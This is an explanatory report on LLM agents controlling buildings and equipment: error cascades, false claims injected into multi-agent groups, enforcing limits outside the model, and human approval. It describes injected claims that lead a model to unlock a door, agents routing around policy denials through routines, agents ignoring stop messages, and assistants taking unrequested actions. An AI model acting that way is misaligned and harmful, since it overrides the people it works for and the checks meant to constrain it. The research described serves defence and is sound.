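Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because of a cascade of rising voltage, which load shedding could not stop. The official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found a combination of causes, most of them linked to voltage control (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026).

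Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded power lines produce it and raise the voltage. The table combines the official timings with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillated in two episodes. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage |
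| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnected in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
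| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |

Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, the voltage rose, and other plants disconnected to protect themselves. Spanish rules left little margin, since they allowed the voltage on the main network to reach 435 kV at times but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some generators disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

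Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. Operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. By 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed mainly for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency.

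No language model was involved, so the blackout is evidence about the grid, not about agents. It shows that protective devices can spread a fault when each one protects only its own plant. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the operators responded to the oscillations with actions agreed in advance, which made the voltage problem worse. An agent given a list of standard remedies could also make a problem worse by following it.

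An agent that began to respond at 12:32 would probably also have finished too late. The plants disconnected within 78 seconds of the first drop in output, about as long as GPT-5.1 needed on average for one explicit household command in *SimuHome*. The investigators recommend controlling the reactors automatically, which needs no language model.

### When one agent's error becomes another's input

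Agents can also spread an error through what they tell each other. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in groups of agents built with six common frameworks and tracked which agents repeated or relied on those claims. The agents worked on data analysis, mathematics and factual questions, and did not control any devices.

In one experiment, researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the standing instructions of one agent in each group of three or four. Every agent ended up accepting the notice in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2 per cent did in the sixth. Several groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

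The error behind these figures was very likely to spread because it was placed in the agents' standing instructions, which agents normally treat as authoritative. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely affected the final result. The success rate was near zero in almost every combination of framework and task, and the highest was 46.7 per cent. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, the success rate rose to between 85 and 100 per cent in five frameworks, and to between 32 and 52 per cent in the sixth, CrewAI.

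How far an error spread also depended on which agent made it first. In two frameworks, a manager assigned work to the other agents and collected their results. An error that began with the manager reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9 per cent of them in one framework and 9.7 per cent in the other. A building system organised this way would be most exposed to errors by its coordinating agent.

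Xie and colleagues model the spread with an equation similar to those for infectious diseases. If sᵢ is the chance that agent i currently accepts the error, its chance in the next round is

(1 − δ) · sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ)]

Here β is the chance that one mistaken agent convinces another in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error. The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i receives. In groups where all the agents could read each other's messages, the best-fitting β was 0.37. Four mistaken agents would then convince another agent in a round 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84 per cent of the time. The model treats the four messages as independent evidence, although all four may repeat the same original mistake.

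The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so the agents almost never dropped what they had picked up. However, this test tracked a meaningless codeword, so the agents had nothing to correct.

The researchers also derive that an error should grow at first if β · ρ > δ, where ρ measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. This test can miss serious cases. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. An error can travel down the chain without feedback and reach the last agent, which may operate the valve.

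### What raises or lowers the spread

The main defence that Xie and colleagues tested splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and, in its stricter modes, looks up more of the uncertain claims. The table compares its three modes with other defences, using averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. A result counts as usable only if the agents also finished the task.

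| Defence | Results free of the error | Usable results free of the error | Average time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 92 s |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 150 s |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 180 s |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 218 s |
| Safety check on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 99 s |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 65 s |

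The last two kept many errors out of the final result, mostly by preventing the agents from producing anything useful. In a building, an agent team that stops working may leave equipment running on its last settings.

The system also has to act on what the checks find. When the researchers kept the checks but stopped blocking or returning false claims, only 3.1 per cent of results were free of the error, against 2.2 per cent with no defence. The good results also depended on a reference collection that contained the right answers. An agent that receives a false water level needs a sensor to detect the error, because documents can't show the current level.

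Free-text messages make such checks harder. "The tank is about half full" omits the sensor, the exact value and the time of measurement, so the next agent cannot tell whether the statement is an old reading, a guess or something the sender heard from a third agent. A structured record such as "level 52 per cent, sensor 3, measured at 14:02" includes all three, so ordinary software can reject the reading once it is too old. The record can still be false, but an agent or a person can trace it. The experiments support part of this argument. When the researchers stopped splitting messages into separate claims, the share of results free of the error fell to 40 per cent and varied widely between runs.

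Agents that share a model can be less useful as checks on each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs, and that agents tend to reinforce each other's errors. Suppose two agents each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1 per cent of faults. If the mistakes come entirely from a shared weakness, both miss the same 10 per cent, and the second agent catches none of the faults the first misses. Using different models would probably help, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

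Equipment can make a false report look true in a way that the text experiments could not. Suppose one agent wrongly reports a leak in a cooling loop, and another closes the supply valve, which lowers the pressure beyond it. A third agent reads the low pressure, which is a true measurement, and takes it as proof of the leak. To avoid this mistake, the third agent needs to know about the valve command as well as the pressure.

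### Do agents make cascades likelier?

A cascade needs links between devices, and many of those links existed long before language models. The case that agents will make cascades likelier rests on four premises:

1. Agents connect equipment that people used to operate separately.
2. They leave less time between a signal and a command.
3. Many agents make the same mistake together.
4. The protections around the equipment fail to contain the result.

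An agent can add a connection, such as one between an email inbox and a boiler, but the events in Lviv and Spain show that equipment can be tightly connected without an agent. How much connection an agent adds depends on how many devices it can write to and whether they share a supply, so an agent that controls a single lamp adds almost none.

A shorter delay can help or do harm. In Spain, people needed more time than they had, and faster control of the reactors would have helped. In the Yokohama office, occupants applied the recommended setpoints themselves, so they could have ignored a bad one. Removing that step would speed up both correct and mistaken commands. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an international assessment which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails.

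The size of a cascade may depend most on whether agents make the same mistake at the same time. For example, 100,000 heating agents might each have a 1 per cent chance a day of wrongly switching on a 3 kW heater. If the mistakes are independent, about 1,000 heaters come on at scattered times each day, and their combined 3 MW is too little to disturb the grid. If the mistakes all come from one shared fault that appears on 1 per cent of days, the agents add 300 MW about once in a hundred days. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases. However, the evidence that agents share weaknesses comes mostly from text tasks, and real homes would differ in their equipment, settings and timing.

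Protections often stop a fault from spreading, as they did in most of the grid simulations by Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, and a slow valve motor prevents a violent surge. In the Iberian blackout, however, load shedding worked correctly but faced a kind of failure it was not meant for. Agents could issue commands that are normal individually, such as shutting down the fourth pump to save energy, but that combine in unusual ways designers did not plan for.

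A counterargument is that agents could notice faults sooner than people, because they can go through thousands of readings and maintenance notes without tiring. The Iberian grid's voltage had begun to vary noticeably by 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and slides from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, EPRG (2026), describe the later rise as not unexpected. An agent might have warned operators that they had little voltage margin left, although a conventional alarm could have done so too.

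Software can also monitor the agents. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tracks how strongly agents influence each other through messages, shared memory, tools and actions. It raises an alarm when this influence grows and its main patterns become more closely linked. In tests, it detected spreading attacks earlier and more accurately than the alternatives, and added less than 1 per cent to the running time. It would miss a surge caused by one agent's single command because it monitors agents, not pipes.

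Noticing a fault is useful only if the agent interprets it correctly and has time to act. In *SimuHome*, GPT-4.1 rarely corrected its scheduling failures by inspecting the home, though newer models may do better. Time is a harder limit, because even a correct diagnosis would come too late to stop a two-second surge. Agents have a better chance with slower changes, such as a building cooling or a tank filling.

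Agents seem more likely to make cascades larger than to make them more frequent, mainly where one agent, or many copies of it, can command equipment that shares water, air or power. The added coupling comes mostly from permission to write, which an agent does not need in order to detect faults and give early warning. An agent with read-only permission cannot operate equipment itself, though it can still cause harm if an operator acts on a false alarm.

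## Limits enforced outside the model

Removing an agent's write permission is the simplest way to stop a harmful command, whatever text the model produces. Other limits block only some commands, so the agent can still do part of its job. Software or hardware that the model cannot bypass or change enforces all of these limits.

If an owner writes "never unlock the front door" in the prompt, the model processes that sentence along with everything else in its input, and the unlocking tool still works. If the owner instead removes the tool, or sets the lock's software to reject the agent's unlock commands, the door stays locked even when the model ignores the rule. An agent that can edit its own permissions could undo this protection.

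*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in real products and found that five relied on the model to obey written instructions in the prompt. Separate software often enforces developers' rules, but end users' rules mostly stay in the prompt, so a homeowner's rules are likely to have weaker protection.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker

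*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using a front-door lock. A language model controlled the lock and received unlock requests from other agents. A valid request had to meet seven conditions. For example, the requesting agent needed a current permit for that door, and a phone, camera or button must have detected a resident within the past 30 seconds.

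The researchers tested four open-weight models in six configurations. Each unauthorised request broke one condition, and half also included an unsupported claim, for example that someone had already confirmed the resident was home.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised requests accepted |
|---|---|
| No rule | 87% |
| A one-line rule to confirm that the resident is home | 91% |
| All seven conditions in the prompt | 25% |
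| A second language model that checks each request | 18% |
| Ordinary software that checks the seven conditions | 0% |

The unsupported claims had the most effect when a model would otherwise have taken no action. With no rule, Mistral Small checked the home's state and took no action on 58 of 60 plain requests. When the same requests came with a claim, it unlocked the door 53 times.

The software was bound to score perfectly because it applied the same conditions that defined an unauthorised request. In a separate test, it also accepted all 150 valid requests, while the second language model blocked up to 40 per cent of them, depending on which model was used. Each software check took about a millisecond. The tests did not involve a real lock.

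The full written policy worked better for most models than the 25 per cent average suggests. When the faulty value was plainly wrong, four of the six configurations never unlocked the door. They mostly failed on values that were almost correct, such as a name with an extra space or a reading one or two seconds too old. Few honest requests would contain such errors, but an attacker could look for errors that unlock the door.

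A better model cannot solve a different problem, which is missing information. "Open the inlet valve" is a safe command when a tank is 50 per cent full and an unsafe one when it is 96 per cent full. A checker that receives only the words has identical input in both cases. If it allows the command with probability *q* each time, the expected number of correct answers across the two cases is

q + (1 − q) = 1

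so it can do no better than one out of two on average.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested this with 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair used the same command in two situations that called for opposite answers, and a model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

| Model | Command only | Command and safety rules | Command, rules and equipment's state |
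|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without access to the equipment's state were luck, since the models gave different answers to identical inputs. Stronger models than these small ones would probably do better in the last column, but no model could do better in the first two except by chance.

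### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What it does | Device example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Allows readings but no commands | The agent can read a boiler's temperature but has no tool for changing it |
| Permission by device and action | Allows only named actions on named devices | The agent may lock the front door but not unlock it |
| Allowed range | Rejects values outside a minimum and maximum | A bedroom setpoint must be between 16 and 24 °C |
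| Limit on rate of change | Restricts how far or how fast a value can move | A damper moves by at most 5 percentage points a minute |
| Required conditions | Allows a command only while certain facts hold | An inlet valve opens only if a new reading shows the tank is under 80 per cent full |
| Hard-wired interlock | Blocks or stops an action through a physical device | A float switch cuts the inlet valve's power at 95 per cent, and a spring closes the valve |

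*HearthNet* (2026), a system for coordinating smart-home agents, issues short-lived permits that name the agent, the device, the operation and any limits on its values. The device's software rejects a command if the permit has expired or belongs to an earlier version of the home's records, so an agent cannot use an old permit after the situation has changed.

One tool may need several limits. *APEXA* (2026) lets an agent operate motors at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. Before any motor moves, the server checks that motor's limit switches, permitted positions and speed. It also guards against moves longer than half the motor's range and caps how long a motor can run continuously.

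Interlocks can also be in software. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a mirror-coating machine. The machine's interlocks apply to commands from both the operators' panels and the agent, so the agent has no separate route around them. But they depend on the control software, whereas a hard-wired interlock still works if that software crashes or an attacker alters it.

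### Which limits stop four wrong commands

The table below applies the six limits to four wrong commands from earlier sections:

- The agent sends 72 to a thermostat that expects degrees Celsius.
- Injected text makes the agent start a pump.
- An old reading shows a tank half full, so the agent opens the inlet valve, but the tank is actually 96 per cent full.
- The agent fully opens an outdoor-air damper when it is −10 °C outside.

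The agent's normal work includes heating, filling the tank and ventilation, but not running the pump.

| Limit | 72 °C setpoint | Injected pump start | Outdated tank reading | Fully opened damper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Permission by device and action | Lets it through | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Allowed range | Stops it | Lets it through, because "on" is a valid value | Lets it through, because "open" is a valid value | Lets it through, because 100% is normal in mild weather |
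| Limit on rate of change | Slows it | Lets it through | Lets it through | Slows it |
| Required conditions | Lets it through, unless a rule covers it | Stops it only if a listed condition fails | Stops it | Stops it if the rule includes the outdoor temperature |
| Hard-wired interlock | Protects the boiler, but the room may overheat | Stops it only if a switch trips, for example because the pump is dry | Stops it | Stops the fan once the air is dangerously cold |

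Read-only access is the only limit that stops all four, but it also stops the agent from doing any of its work. The other limits cover different mistakes, so an agent that can write to equipment usually needs several.

Some of these limits succeed only because of the details of the case. The range stops 72 °C but would not stop a smaller conversion error that gave 24 °C. The permission stops the pump only because pumping is not part of the agent's work. If it were, the software would need another condition, such as an operator's signed order for that pump.

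The tank check works only if the software takes its own reading. If it accepts the level supplied by the agent, the outdated figure passes the check.

A rate limit mainly gives people and other controls time to respond. At 5 percentage points a minute, the damper takes 16 minutes to open from 20 to 100 per cent. The heating coil cannot keep up once the damper is more than 42 per cent open, which happens after about four and a half minutes.

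### Policy engines for home agents

A policy engine is software that checks each tool call against a set of rules and allows or denies it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing such rules. AWS considers enforcement outside the model practical only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

*Childproofing the Control Plane*, a blog post from February 2026, contains sample Cedar rules for an OpenClaw agent connected to Home Assistant. They forbid unlocking doors and disarming alarms, and permit changes to lights and heating. Another rule permits changes to the bedroom temperature only in the evening when someone is home. These rules are a sketch, because the blogger had attached Cedar to OpenClaw but had not yet connected the two to Home Assistant.

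The samples show how easily a rule can fail to cover what it was meant to cover. None of them limits the temperature, so they would permit a setpoint of 72 °C. The rule against opening the garage applies only to an item called "garage_devices", not to the doors in that group. The garage would stay closed anyway, because Cedar denies any action that no rule permits. This default makes a forgotten or faulty prohibition much less dangerous.

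When Cedar denies a call, the agent receives the denial as a result and plans again. According to *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026), it may then choose a safer action, ask for approval or give up. It might also find another way to achieve the same effect, such as starting an "arriving home" routine that unlocks a door it cannot unlock directly. The rules therefore have to cover routines as well as devices.

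*Mesa-core*, a software library already in use for Home Assistant agents, gives each device one of four modes: the agent can act freely, must ask first, can only read, or has no access. By default, the agent can control lights freely, locks and alarms are off-limits, and it must ask before using anything else. Owners can add limits on values and times, such as a maximum speaker volume after 22:00. If the library cannot verify something, it blocks the action.

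In a test published by the library's developer, a server using *Mesa-core* blocked every action on off-limits devices, while servers without it blocked 10 to 16 per cent of such actions. The comparison mostly shows how little protection the other servers offered, and not whether owners would choose the right mode for each device.

### The smart-home resilience study

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, October 2026) tested how well agents respond when something in a home has already failed. The study used six models and two sets of tasks. One set had 250 multi-device requests, some of which the home could not carry out. The other had 25 failures in categories such as power cuts, conflicting sensor readings, faulty updates and threats to life.

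The researchers scored the models' commands against an answer key using the F1 score, which falls when a model misses a necessary command or adds an unnecessary one. The best score on ordinary requests was 89.9 per cent. On the failures, scores ranged from 33.2 to 48.6 per cent. A failure can have more than one good response, so these scores may understate how well the models did.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that agents that work step by step handle failures better than models that answer in one go, but their figures only weakly support this. Grok's score, the highest, rose from 47.0 to 48.6 per cent, but each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Two other models' scores fell with the same method.

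The researchers also ran agents in a live Home Assistant installation with both real and dummy devices. They wrote the agents' tools by hand, gave the agents no access to the operating system, and used a temporary access key that the owner could revoke. When the researchers asked for something in a restricted area, the agent tried to get it with its permitted tools and failed.

These limits held in informal trials, but the researchers left out all critical devices. They also avoided Home Assistant's more restrictive interface for language models because it does not support administrative tasks. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents handle failures than about whether these limits would protect a lock or a boiler.

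### Harmful commands that pass the checks

Some commands are harmless individually but harmful together. Suppose a circuit can carry 5 kW and an agent may switch on any of three 2 kW heaters. Any two are safe, but all three would draw 6 kW. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it would permit all three. A circuit breaker would prevent the overload, but no such device exists for most harmful combinations.

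InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension of Cedar whose rules can take earlier tool calls into account. Such a rule could cap the heaters' total load. But if the agent sends three requests at once, a rule that adds up only completed calls permits them all, because none has completed yet. Adding up requests instead would let the rule reject the third. InfoQ illustrates the same problem with three payments of $2,000 and a limit of $5,000.

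Rules with conditions about past events require the engine to have a complete and trustworthy log, and Cedar's tools for formally analysing rules do not work on those conditions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine records the events of each session. That record would not include a heater that someone had switched on by hand, so a rule for equipment should also use the measured load.

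Another approach is to list conflicting actions in advance. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026), language models choose from ten defensive measures for a network of connected devices, and ordinary software rejects any set that contains a listed conflict. No such set took effect in test runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, as the design guarantees. Ten measures form only 45 pairs, but a building with 200 controllable points has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, far too many for people to review one by one.

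A harmful value can also lie inside the allowed range. The coating machine's safety layer protects the equipment but has no model of the coating process, so it would accept settings that produce a useless mirror. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter with a similar gap. It caps the radio power an agent can use in a physics laboratory but does not check whether the experiment makes sense.

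Narrower ranges of allowed values help, especially if they change with the equipment's state. Software can also simulate a command before sending it, but neither method can determine what the owner wants. A bedroom setpoint of 16 °C may be right for an empty house but harmful to a newborn baby.

A check can fail when it uses the same faulty sensor as the agent. Suppose the tank's level sensor is stuck at 50 per cent. The agent reads 50, the software takes a new reading of 50, and both accept the command. Checking the reading's age does not help, because a false reading can be recent. Zhan and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker cannot falsify sensor readings. The float switch would still close the valve, because it responds directly to the water level.

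Finally, a protective shutdown can start a cascade, as the stopped fan did in the damper example. Removing the protection would be worse, so it is better to prevent the conditions that trigger it. At −10 °C, limiting the damper to 40 per cent keeps the heat needed at about 56 kW, within the coil's 60 kW capacity. At −20 °C, the same position would need about 80 kW, so the limit must be lower in colder weather.

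### The joint government guidance of December 2025

The OT guidance that CISA published with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries is stricter about language models than about other kinds of AI. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The guidance is voluntary.

"Safety" here means physical safety, such as preventing injury or damage. An agent makes a safety decision when it decides whether a boiler may keep running above its normal pressure, but not necessarily when it chooses a comfortable office temperature. For other kinds of direct control, the agencies advise operators to limit what AI does without a person involved.

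The agencies do not set out their reasoning as a single argument, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A wrong safety decision can injure people or damage equipment.
2. Language models can produce false information that looks plausible, and their decisions can change over time.
3. Operators may be unable to tell why a model made a decision, which makes errors hard to diagnose.
4. When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.
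5. Established methods can make the same safety decisions more reliably.
6. Therefore, language models should not make those decisions.

The first four premises appear in the guidance. The conclusion depends most on the fifth, which is implicit in the guidance's advice to consider established technology before a more complex AI system. The fifth premise is clearly true for an overfilled tank, because a float switch works without interpreting language. It is less certain for a rare combination of faults that no engineer has written a rule for, where the alternative to a model may be a tired operator facing hundreds of alarms.

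Better models weaken the second premise but do not remove it. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions may be excellent for scheduling and still unacceptable as the only protection against an explosion. Greater accuracy also would not change another risk the guidance warns about, that AI can link actions more tightly and so make cascading failure more likely.

The agencies recommend defining thresholds for safe behaviour and using alternative sensors to check the AI's output. They also prefer designs in which the OT network sends data out to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back in. This is a strong form of read-only access, because an attacker who takes over the AI still has no route to the controllers.

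### Advice only, or direct control?

Neubauer and colleagues take a similar position on heating and cooling. For control and optimisation, they recommend "LLM advisory only; physics layer decides". A model can explain what a controller is doing or suggest slow adjustments, but conventional control software makes the final decision.

One person assessed all 66 studies in the paper and judged none ready for use, three close to it and 63 suitable only for research. Another reviewer might have classified some differently. Direct control also brought only a small benefit in the most realistic case of model-based control or optimisation that the paper discusses, a simulation calibrated to a real plant, where it performed 1.9 per cent better than an expert's settings. The paper presents these limits as a reading of current evidence and predicts that stronger safeguards and field tests will make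 more roles possible.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, gave agents a more active role. When equipment fails, their agents choose the corrective action, and no person approves it. The system works in five steps:

1. Monitoring software detects the fault and identifies it.
2. A planning agent uses a database of the plant's equipment and rules to choose a state that the plant can safely move to.
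3. An action agent chooses the commands, such as opening a valve or lowering a setpoint.
4. A simulation predicts the result, and ordinary software checks it. The plan must respect the interlocks, operating limits and permitted rates of change, and the plant must recover quickly enough.
5. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reasons and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

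The researchers tested two simulated processes. One was a mixing plant with four tanks, in which the agents chose which pumps and valves to turn on. The other was a chemical reactor, in which the agents adjusted the setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each model.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
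| Mixing plant: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing plant: failed pump, blockage or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reactor: dirty cooling surfaces | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All faults | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |

The published totals for the mixing plant are higher, at 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, probably because they include ten runs without a fault.

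In one reactor run, dirt on the cooling surfaces made the temperature rise even with the cooling at its maximum. The agents reduced the inflow, so the reaction produced less heat. Production fell, but the reactor kept running. A simple shutdown rule would also have protected the equipment, but it would have stopped production.

GPT-4o-mini's errors in the mixing plant also show why the checks matter. With the worn pump, it selected every device the plan required but often turned on the main pump as well. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, all six runs that needed another attempt ended without an acceptable plan, despite repeated feedback.

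In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure if the conventional safety system had to take over, even if the plant stayed safe. The success rates therefore measure how often the agents found an acceptable plan. They don't measure how often the checks would approve a harmful one, which matters more for safety.

Even after 80 runs without a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent runs without a dangerous error.

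The tests were favourable in other ways too. The agents did not have to diagnose the fault, and the simulation used to check their plans had to represent the plant accurately. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation cannot test a plan against a fault that nobody has modelled. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average run took 33 seconds in the mixing plant and 52 seconds in the reactor, which is too slow for faults that need an immediate response.

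Control theory offers a more general argument for some direct control. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a system stays close to its target if two conditions hold. The ordinary controller must be able to absorb limited disturbances, and the model's error must have a known maximum. Once any starting disturbance has died away,

|x| ≤ γ(δ)

where x is the distance from the target, δ is the largest possible error and γ is a function that describes how strongly the equipment responds to errors.

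An allowed range can limit how far an agent's commands move a device from its target. If a room's target is 21 °C and software restricts the agent's setpoint to between 18 and 24 °C, even the worst command leaves the room only about three degrees from the target, provided the heating and cooling work normally. This is true even if the model is inaccurate. But staying close to a target is not always enough, since a three-degree error could ruin medicine in a refrigerator.

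Both sides rely on conventional software to enforce physical limits, and they differ mainly on whether a person must also approve each action. Direct control is easiest to defend where the worst command the limits allow is tolerable, as with an office setpoint. Direct control of a reactor needs much stronger evidence, because safety depends on the simulation and checks being right about faults that may never have occurred before.

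## Human approval, stopping and fallback

A command can fall within software limits and still not be what the owner wants, so many systems also rely on a person to catch harmful commands. "Human oversight" can mean approving a command before it runs, watching the equipment and intervening, or taking over by hand. In each case, the person needs time, independent information and skill.

| Form of oversight | Time | Independent information | Skill |
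|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a command | The equipment can wait for an answer | The device's real state, and where the instruction came from | Judging what the command would do |
| Watching and intervening | The person can stop the process before it does harm | A sensor or alarm that works without the agent | Recognising a fault and knowing how to stop it |
| Taking over by hand | Staff can reach the equipment and keep running it, perhaps for days | Local gauges and physical inspection | Operating the equipment without the agent or central software |

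Someone may be able to approve an agent's actions but not take over when it fails. For example, a homeowner who can sensibly approve a change from 19 to 21 °C may not know how to restart the boiler.

Intervening also requires a way to stop the agent without relying on it to obey, since messages telling it to stop may fail, as they did in the OpenClaw inbox case. Cutting off the agent's write access at the server or controller is more reliable. This blocks new commands but doesn't reverse earlier ones, so a valve the agent has already opened stays open until someone closes it.

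### Can a person act in time?

Intervention prevents harm only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

Here t_harm is the time from the wrong command to the harm, and t_act includes the time the equipment takes to respond.

Suppose an agent turns off the heating in a frail person's home when it is −10 °C outside. The rooms start at 21 °C, and the resident is at risk below 16 °C. At 19 °C an alarm alerts a caretaker, who needs 10 minutes to decide what to do and an hour to get there and restore the heating. The table applies the earlier cooling formula to a heavy building with a time constant of 50 hours and a light one with a time constant of 10 hours.

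The last row is for the earlier example of the 1,200-metre water main with a valve that closes in one second, assuming that an alarm sounds immediately, the operator decides in 5 seconds and the valve takes one second to reopen.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy building | 3 h 20 min | 10 min | 1 h | 4 h 30 min | 8 h 48 min |
| Light building | 40 min | 10 min | 1 h | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 46 min |
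| Water main | 0 s | 5 s | 1 s | 6 s | 1 s |

The caretaker has hours to spare in the heavy building but arrives about four minutes too late in the light one. An alarm set at 20 °C would go off 20 minutes earlier, early enough for the caretaker to arrive in time. Slow cooling helps in the heavy building only if somebody notices it. If the agent turned off the heating at 22:00 and nobody noticed until 08:00, the rooms would already be below 16 °C.

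Protection against the pressure surge in the water main has to come from the equipment, such as the slow valve motor described earlier or a relief valve, because no alarm setting could prevent the surge.

Approval could still prevent the surge, because the valve stays open while the operator decides. Waiting is a problem only when the delay does harm, for example when the agent needs permission to close the inlet valve of a tank that is about to overflow. The local controller should be able to close that inlet valve without approval.

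Readings age while a request waits for approval, so the software should check the conditions again after a late approval and discard requests that have waited too long.

### Approval fatigue

People who are asked to approve too many requests stop examining them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Control room operators have long had a similar problem with alarms. Industry guidance treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

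In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also found that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The operators therefore lacked both time and reliable information.

People can avoid an agent's approval requests by approving everything in advance, as the user did in the mock-up pump test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative requests in 31, with some overlap. Some users chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

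A short approval request can cover many actions it doesn't list. Approving a command to run a setup script, for example, authorises all the code in the script, and approving an "arriving home" routine authorises every step in it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three permission systems with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

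| Permission system | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | Unrequested actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

In the second system, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who still approved nearly half of them. In the third, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants reported feeling in control under all three systems.

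Some of the approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Without that action, the approval rate for people who decided on every action falls from 40 to 32 per cent. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group that set rules, which makes the comparison with that group less reliable.

People who decided on every action averaged about 8 seconds per decision. The session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after months of requests. But the results give little reason to think that fewer requests alone would make people examine them carefully.

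### What a useful request shows

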